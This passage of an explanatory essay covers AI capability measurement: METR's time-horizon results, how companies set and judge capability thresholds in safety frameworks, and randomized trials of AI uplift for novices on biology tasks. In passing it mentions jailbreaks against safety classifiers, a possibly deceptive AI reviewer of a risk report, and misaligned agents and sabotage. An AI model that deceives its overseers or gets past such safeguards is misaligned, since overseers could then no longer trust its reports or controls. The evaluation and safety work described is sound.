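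Models soon outgrew the larger suite as well. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) said the organization needed longer tasks, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and the range for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours.

### The November 2026 results

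METR published results from new and harder tasks on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by then. If the new rate held, models would reach the one-month horizon around September 2027, more than a year before the original range began.

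The full title of the report adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is practical. To time a 100-hour task, METR has to find several people willing to spend more than two weeks on it, and some of them will fail. Long projects also tend to have goals that a computer can't check.

METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt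 Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The new tasks are more realistic, but they lack some of what made the time horizon attractive. A grade of "borderline" depends on the grader and can't be plotted in hours. METR's original measure worked best on the work that AI companies also find easiest to train for, because automatic grading makes both measurement and training easier.

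### Who uses the number

Forecasters have probably used the measure most. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra says she extended the trend to a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She began to doubt this forecast in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original median, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. *METR Time Horizons* uses the January update to estimate that horizons were growing tenfold a year, and treats this as a sign that human-level AI might be about three years away. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

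The press also took up the measure. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be waiting for the latest update to one graph. Nguyen and Fithian add that the New York Times compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They presume that the graph has also convinced people that investing in AI will bring returns, but offer no evidence that anyone has invested because of it. They say more definitely that it helped start advocacy for slowing AI down, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

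AI companies have used it less directly. METR relied heavily on GPT-5's time horizon when it concluded, in an August 2025 report prepared with access from OpenAI, that the model was unlikely to pose certain catastrophic risks. METR also prioritizes measurements that people will use to assess the risks of autonomous AI. Anthropic's 2024 policy used the ability to do a range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint, but that was before METR published its method. There is little sign that companies have since tied specific safeguards to specific time horizons. Because the estimates have such wide ranges, a rule that took effect at, say, 20 hours would be hard to defend.

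The measure therefore became influential without a firm link to any decision. Much of the best checking also came from people who had no decision to make. Two academics and a forum user found important weaknesses because METR had published its data, and they didn't need a regulator to prompt them. METR's interest in risk explains why it responded to the lack of long tasks by continuing to pay for more. But it would also have needed those tasks to keep extending the graph, which forecasters and journalists would have wanted even if no company had ever made a safety commitment.

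METR's most direct recent work for a company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relied on a different kind of evidence, including internal information. It examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, one of the dangers that RE-Bench was supposed to help detect. Newsroom America reports that METR found a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check that conclusion the way Nguyen and Fithian checked the time horizon.

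## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. In it, the company names levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and states what it will do when a model reaches one. By contrast, nobody has to act when a model scores 90% on an academic benchmark such as MMLU, and METR's time horizon became famous without any company tying a particular safeguard to it. If any advance in evaluation depended on governance, it is most likely testing for these thresholds.

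### From a threat to a decision

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its treatment of biological weapons shows how the parts fit together. With the threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the process has seven steps:

1. The company works out who could cause the harm and how, which is the threat model. Here it is an individual or small group with modest resources who wants to kill many people with a known biological agent.
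2. It identifies the enabling capability, meaning what a model would have to contribute. These people lack expertise, so the danger is a model that can stand in for an expert.
3. It sets the threshold. Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
4. It chooses stand-in tests, because nobody can safely test the threshold itself, and decides which scores would count as a warning.
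5. It adds a safety margin, so that it acts before a model reaches the threshold.
6. It lists the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model.
7. It decides whether to release the model, on condition that those safeguards are in place.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a safety buffer of 6× in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. It also required retesting after every 4× increase. If a model only just cleared the tests, its effective compute could therefore increase fourfold before the next round and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold. This margin relied on predicting how a model's ability to help with weapons grows with compute. By October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that nobody could do so with confidence,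 and it replaced the number with informal estimates.

The later steps are easiest to follow for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, and another group had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, which was below Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8 times.

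Opus 4 scored below the cut-off, but the margin was too small to be conclusive. Anthropic gives the 63% score as accurate to within 13 points, a range of 50% to 76%, which would mean an uplift of roughly two to three times. The uplift also depends on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22%, the same AI-assisted plans would have produced an uplift of 2.86 times, above the cut-off. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, which suggests a lower risk. But Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the model at length in a separate exercise, thought it substantially raised the risk in parts of the process.

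Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections and activated them. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had an uplift of 1.70 times and kept the baseline ASL-2 protections.

The threat model also affected how Anthropic interpreted ordinary test scores. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.7% on a multiple-choice virology test, compared with an average of 22.1% for human experts, and Anthropic still kept it at ASL-2. A multiple-choice test is weak evidence about a project that takes months, even though nearly doubling the experts' score would stand out on a leaderboard.

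Anthropic gave numerical cut-offs for the planning trial and for a set of long virology tasks that it developed with Deloitte and two other specialist organisations. For LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientists, it gave no cut-off and only compared models with a human baseline. This is roughly what one would expect if research supplied general measures of biological skill and the framework created the need for tests with cut-offs.

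Anthropic then stopped running the planning trial on its strongest models. It now applies ASL-3 to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves the trial for weaker models whose safeguards are still undecided. The February 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats Opus 4's result. This is good evidence that Anthropic ran the trial to decide on safeguards, and that it lost its main reason to keep measuring once it had decided.

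### The tests came before the policies

When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 in early 2023, OpenAI had published no rule about what it would do after a bad result. That May, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed making dangerous capability evaluations a regular part of AI development. They argued that the results should inform decisions about training, release and security. About four months passed before any company adopted this link between tests and decisions.

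Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have done so, and note that the frameworks have since served as a model for laws in California, New York and the EU.

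Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of these policies, agrees that the interest in testing came first. He hoped the policies would lead people to tie capabilities to threat models and help them agree on whether AI was becoming dangerous. He was looking back at his own project, but he gave the policies less credit than he could have, and the dates support his account.

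Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI's came three months later and Google DeepMind's came eight months later. They probably imitated Anthropic, but people at all three companies had already worked on the same paper, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written similar policies anyway. In either case, they were designing rules for releasing models, and it is hard to find an academic or product team that was working towards the same thing for other reasons.

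### Thresholds without a regulator

Outside AI, though, people have long tied measurements to decisions without a regulator. The engineers of the Brooklyn Bridge designed its cables to be about six times as strong as necessary, so the cables were still strong enough when a supplier fraudulently provided weak wire. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers and insured the ones that met its standards, nearly 50 years before American engineers issued a national boiler code. Software companies hold back a release when they find a severe enough security flaw.

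Banking offers the closest parallel to the rival explanation, because a company built a measure for its own protection and regulators later borrowed it. By the early 1990s, J.P. Morgan was using an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day, known as value at risk, to keep traders within limits. It published the method in 1994, and in 1996 international banking regulators decided to let banks use similar models to calculate how much capital they needed.

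An AI company could have done the same. Customers might leave after a disaster, victims might sue, and a stolen model is a commercial loss whatever the thief does with it. So governance is not the only possible source of the general structure of threat model, margin, threshold and decision.

The argument is weaker for the particular harms in these frameworks. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and banks can measure their trading losses daily, but there is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to set a premium. The insurer and the bank also bore the losses themselves. An estimate in Anthropic's February report puts the US cost of COVID-19 at about $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay, so most of the cost of a comparable attack would fall on other people. A company protecting only itself would probably set thresholds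 for fraud, data leaks and bad medical advice, but would have much less reason to pay for a trial to assess bioweapons risk.

Because a published company commitment counts as governance demand, every framework is a product of governance by definition. A fairer comparison is with an unpublished release rule that a company wrote only to limit its liability. Such rules may have existed without outsiders knowing.

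### The zone of ambiguity

Setting a capability threshold is easier than telling whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026, and wrote that the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers". It had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the study finished.

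The February report gives three reasons for the uncertainty. Anthropic doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't easily learn from instructions. The tests use harmless stand-ins, which may be easier or harder than the real task. More test questions or narrower error bars would not help much with any of these problems.

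Karnofsky had expected that a model would at some point cross a recognisable line, and that the company would then use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single line could come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince everyone else.

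This is poor progress by Karnofsky's own standard, that companies should eventually resolve their key open questions. When Anthropic dropped its numerical safety margin in October 2024, it wrote that the science was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large the margin should be. Sixteen months later, it couldn't say with confidence whether some models had crossed the thresholds. It had money and full access to the models throughout, and its policy depended on knowing whether they had crossed.

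Defenders reasonably reply that the question had become harder to answer. Early models did badly on simple quizzes, which was reassuring enough. The tests were still useful in 2025 for ruling out danger from Sonnet 4, but they stopped giving clear results as models got close to the threshold, where a company most needs them.

The 2023 version of the policy required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic found that this led teams to focus on testing often at the expense of more comprehensive tests and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Those omissions make a model look weaker than it is, so a safety test could miss a dangerous capability.

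That review can count in the defenders' favour, since a company with a published standard looked for its own shortcomings and found some. Anthropic said it would track such gaps systematically from then on. But this is hard to call an advance, because it brought Anthropic's tests up to methods that capability researchers already used routinely.

### What the policy did improve

Karnofsky's clearest example of the policy forcing progress is a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's researchers developed these separate AI models to watch conversations and block dangerous material. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company needed protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. Karnofsky says the researchers made this a priority largely because of the policy. He considers it just as important that the policy got busy people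 in many departments to cooperate on running the classifiers, keeping their cost down, and deciding which customers could have exemptions.

The classifiers needed their own tests. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions, and more than 100 of them take part in a typical month. In February 2026 the company set a public goal of building an internal method by January 1, 2027 that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all of those hackers combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on October 6 with an automated system, which it compared with bug bounties from April to September.

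Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, so an outside check would be welcome. Still, the work improved one kind of evaluation, and it had a documented governance purpose and a deadline. But that kind of evaluation measures whether a safeguard holds rather than what the underlying model could do for an attacker.

Feedback probably explains the difference. Someone testing a classifier learns immediately whether a jailbreak worked and can try thousands more the same day, but someone estimating how much a model would help a novice with a months-long project has no correct answer to check the estimate against. Urgency and money speed up work when people can tell whether they are succeeding. The defenders assume that high stakes will expose weak tests, but people can only see that a test is weak if they eventually learn the right answer.

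### Pressure on the judgement

When the evidence is ambiguous, the consequences of crossing a threshold influence the judgement of whether a model has crossed it. The pressure Karnofsky described to conclude that models were below a threshold came from the highest ones. Anthropic's old policy implied that a model past them would need protection from state-backed thieves. RAND, a research organisation, had described the strongest version of that protection as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet the required standard in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Yet Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years.

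At the lower threshold, by contrast, Anthropic turned on the safeguards even though Opus 4 had scored below the cut-off in the planning trial, a result it could have used as an excuse not to. It has since said that the cost of the safeguards was reasonable. The evidence was similarly unclear in both cases, but the company leaned towards caution when the cost was reasonable and felt pressure against it when the cost was not. High stakes may improve a test that can give a clear answer, but when the test is vague, they mostly put pressure on whoever has to interpret it.

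Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can require a lot of interpretation, as Anthropic's two thresholds for automating AI research show. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The risk report published two weeks later relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model.

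METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found the survey weak because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public sign that the model was automating a whole field of research.

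### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Under the old version, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 protections as a commitment but makes protection against state-backed theft a recommendation. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in some cases, for example if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close to building one.

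Anthropic's old promise was less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version of its framework let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version went further and might have allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections.

Company commitments about tests had also lost some precision before version 3. In 2023 Anthropic's board had to approve the evaluations in advance. From October 2024 the company instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic made the change because fixed tests can miss new risks and because its best tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them. Version 3.4 states that Anthropic "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide the matter.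 The newer approach rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but it mostly gives up the protection of a score fixed in advance, which is harder to explain away afterwards.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind less careful companies, or kept it on paper and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down its own contribution to the risk. They prefer openly dropping the promise. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that a pause would have warned people far more convincingly than a worrying paragraph in a report, and that other companies may copy the looser commitments without the added transparency.

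The rewrite is also a rough natural experiment. If the consequences of crossing a threshold had been distorting Anthropic's judgement, reducing them should have made it easier to admit a crossing. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this conclusion on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2 had described that model as below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

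The timing fits Karnofsky's theory, but there are other explanations. The models had become much more capable since February. The filing was also an amendment to a prospectus, and companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose bad news. Anthropic was not early either, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, had called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

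On November 30 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. The pause came nine months after the company had dropped its promise to pause, which counts against the view that the promise was essential. It is also little evidence for the importance of capability tests, because the threshold finding that preceded it was a forecast about future models, not a test result.

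### Thresholds that move

Between October 2024 and July 2026, Anthropic introduced its threshold for automated AI research, split it in two, merged it again, clarified it and revised it. In the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

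Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which companies use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. Two such years would give 81× (9 × 9), so the threshold requires that gain in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

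The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that is likely to keep accelerating. The clarification is sensible, and it shows how far the threshold has moved from anything a test of one model could measure, since the company has to estimate how fast the whole field would have advanced without AI's help.

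In May 2026, Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It said the new wording followed the threat more closely. In August, it reported that its models might give the relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The models might well have met the old threshold.

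Some of this is the learning that Karnofsky hoped for. Anthropic dates and explains each change, and the early definitions were vague. But when a company rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient. They also can no longer compare this year's finding with last year's, as happens when somebody corrects a benchmark. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by reporting each result under both the old and new wording for a year or so.

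### New method or new document

Version 3 also requires a risk report every three to six months. Companies already publish a system card with each new model that reports its results on various tests. A risk report covers the company as a whole, including some models it uses only internally. It sets out the threat models, test results and safeguards, and rates the overall risk.

Little of this is new as a method. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and Anthropic said in 2024 that safety cases had inspired its process. It had tried the format in 2025 with a report on its ASL-3 safeguards and another on sabotage by AI models. The biological evidence in the first risk report came from tests that Anthropic had already run, and compiling the results did not make them more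 accurate.

The reports do make mistakes easier to find. The August 2026 report disclosed that Anthropic's biological classifiers had not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on its platforms for human feedback, where contractors converse with models and rate them. About 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges there. A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the February report had overlooked those platforms, so Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Tests of the classifiers' strength had not revealed that they were off on those platforms.

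Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model check a draft of the August report's section on misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes, noted the model's conflict of interest and called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and agreed it was fair, but did not expand the report to address it. The use of an AI reviewer with access to internal records is the newest part of the report. It also raises another evaluation problem, which is how much to trust the reviewer when the report is partly about whether such models might deceive people.

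External review is the more promising part. Anthropic must arrange it only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and redactions have removed important information from the public report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has also been able to request a review, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so. The November finding may not trigger the requirement, because Anthropic based the finding on future models rather than on one that has already crossed the threshold.

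Without waiting for the rule, METR assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four companies took part voluntarily. Using one assessor has some of the value of HELM's standard testing conditions, because the companies would otherwise have described themselves in their own terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, with evaluators embedded in the companies.

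## Human trials of AI help with biological tasks

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model would help people with basic scientific training. A quiz can't measure this because it tests only the model. A model may answer virology questions better than most virologists and still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. The beginner might also have found the same information with a search engine. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with AI and what similar people achieve with ordinary resources, so testers have to observe people doing the tasks.

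The best way to measure how much AI helps people with biological tasks is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, set everyone the same task and compare the results. If volunteers chose for themselves, those who picked AI might also be more motivated or better with computers, and researchers couldn't tell whether AI or those traits had helped them. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, especially in large groups.

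### The first trials

Researchers asked whether AI helps people with biological tasks before any AI company had a safety framework. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom exercise, published in 2023, in which chatbots gave non-scientists information that someone could misuse. The exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show whether the chatbots provided anything more than a search engine would have.

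In January 2024, RAND published *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a controlled study in which 15 teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Mouton and colleagues randomly gave some teams the internet alone and others the internet plus a language model from summer 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time). The researchers were concerned that AI was developing faster than governments could oversee it, and RAND lists policy insights among the study's aims.

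OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) about a week later. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and randomly assigned people in each group to use the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. It found "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of answers from participants with GPT-4, too small to be conclusive. OpenAI said it was investing in better evaluation methods as part of its Preparedness Framework, which it had published the month before.

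A forum post announced the result under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. This is a common misreading of inconclusive trials, which may have had too few participants to detect an effect.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, was smaller than OpenAI's, but it contributed to the decision to turn on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Each group had only eight to ten people, whom Anthropic hired through two outside firms. Besides setting a 2.8-fold cut-off for acceptable risk, Anthropic had also estimated that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Anthropic calls the study a controlled trial but doesn't mention random assignment in its description.

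Anthropic explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it wanted evidence from real people in conditions close to the scenario it feared. It also wanted a comparison with the internet, the easiest alternative for an attacker.

Anthropic had also run a pilot in a real laboratory in 2024, with eight people and basic tasks. The pilot showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI. This suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. The sample was too small to settle the question, so Anthropic helped pay for a larger trial.

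Few other companies were doing anything similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's study was 18 months old by then. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had safety frameworks, so a framework evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will keep running human trials.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

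*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the larger trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours each weekday working alone on five standard laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Three of the tasks together stood in for the main steps in producing a virus.

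In a randomized trial, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups received a goal and a list of available supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instruction in how to do the work.

The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The study was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic contributed, and by two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Staff from six AI companies helped with the study's design and operations, but the funders had no authority over either.

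Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

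AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. In Active Site's laboratory, both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the weeks, people with AI came to consider it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

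One of the trial's designers, who works at METR, drew lessons from it in a METR post (2026). The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also gave a first good measure of how well beginners do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. This was progress by Karnofsky's standard of resolving open questions.

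### How many people a trial needs

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, too few to show whether AI helped with the full sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the work was far harder than they had expected.

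Suppose that AI really doubles a beginner's chance of success, from 5% to 10%. A doubling would matter a great deal if the task were making a pathogen. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real, which they call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

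On the bell curve, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. The second bracket measures the chance variation in the two groups, using the same p(1 − p) as the error bars on a benchmark score. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group and roughly 860 in total, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. This would raise the required sample size to about 730 people per group.

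Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. At the same rate per person, a trial with 860 people would cost about $11 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. According to METR's post, people who can run such a study are scarcer than money, since Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year. Finding 860 beginners who are free for eight weeks would also be difficult.

Anthropic's planning trial needed fewer people to get a fairly precise result, partly because graders gave each plan a percentage score, which is more informative than a pass or fail, and partly because the gap between the groups was so large. Anthropic itself describes written plans as much weaker evidence about the real world than laboratory work, but trials of practical skill give imprecise results even with large groups.

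*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, recommends studying in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of aiming for statistical power. It argues that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That may be true of some regulators, but a company deciding whether to release a model without extra safeguards does need one. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) more modestly asks companies to state clearly what a small study could not detect.

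### Results about last year's models

A large trial also takes so long that its results may no longer apply by the time they are published. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while Active Site's participants were in the laboratory. The team gave participants GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end of the sessions, so the trial tested a changing set of tools. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

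Repeating a human trial with a new model requires new volunteers, because the old ones have already learned the task, whereas a tester can reuse a benchmark's questions. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this complaint from interviews with 16 people who run such studies. Some companies also change a model without announcing it. While planning a trial, one interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and could no longer get the earlier version.

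Nine months after publication, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations with the AI models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports that the models of 2025 often gave wrong advice at a planning stage, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Notebooks showed that about half of the AI-assisted participants who reached this stage had not planned correctly, although the original analysis had suggested that nearly all of them had. Some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill may therefore have been caused by wrong advice from the models, and a newer model might help more.

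This reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring. It also supports the pilot's argument for detailed description, because the pass rates alone could not have shown why people failed.

The laboratory results left Anthropic in its "zone of ambiguity". They also came too late for the decision on Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had turned on its stricter safeguards a month before the trial began. METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that companies use in between. This would work only if a company could still tighten its safeguards after release, and a company can't take a model back once it has let people download it.

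### Amazon's trial and its burden of proof

Gupta and colleagues describe a newer study that did affect a release. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts draft attack plans involving four kinds of weapon. One group worked without the model, another used it from the start, and a third wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon tried to give the groups a similar mix of experience with AI, but the paper doesn't mention random assignment.

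The team found no material uplift in biology. It did find uplift for radiological weapons, so Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters before wider release. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the limits. This trial is much more firmly linked to a decision than Active Site's study was. Amazon derived its criteria from the wording of companies' safety frameworks.

Amazon's rule makes uplift hard to establish, though. The AI group's advantage had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, equal at least a tenth of the scale, and appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. These requirements guard against false alarms but make it more likely that a real effect will be missed. Noisy data will tend to lead to a finding of "no material uplift". Anthropic took the opposite approach in May 2025, adding safeguards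 because it could not rule out the danger. Two companies could therefore get the same scores from the same trial and reach different decisions.

### Where the design and the question came from

The design owes little to AI governance. Paskov and colleagues write that it spread to economics and the social sciences from medicine, where researchers spent decades working out how to keep bias out of trials. Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT, the medical checklist for reporting trials. Medical researchers had extended that checklist to AI in 2020, three years before the first frontier safety framework, by adding 14 items, including which version of an algorithm doctors had used.

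AI trials have some problems that drug trials rarely have. One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that patients in a control group usually can't get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, but four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI admitted in the exit survey to using it occasionally. Participants also know whether they are using AI, so researchers can't give half of them a placebo. Trials in schools and offices have the same problems, so researchers would have had to deal with them even if nobody had worried about weapons.

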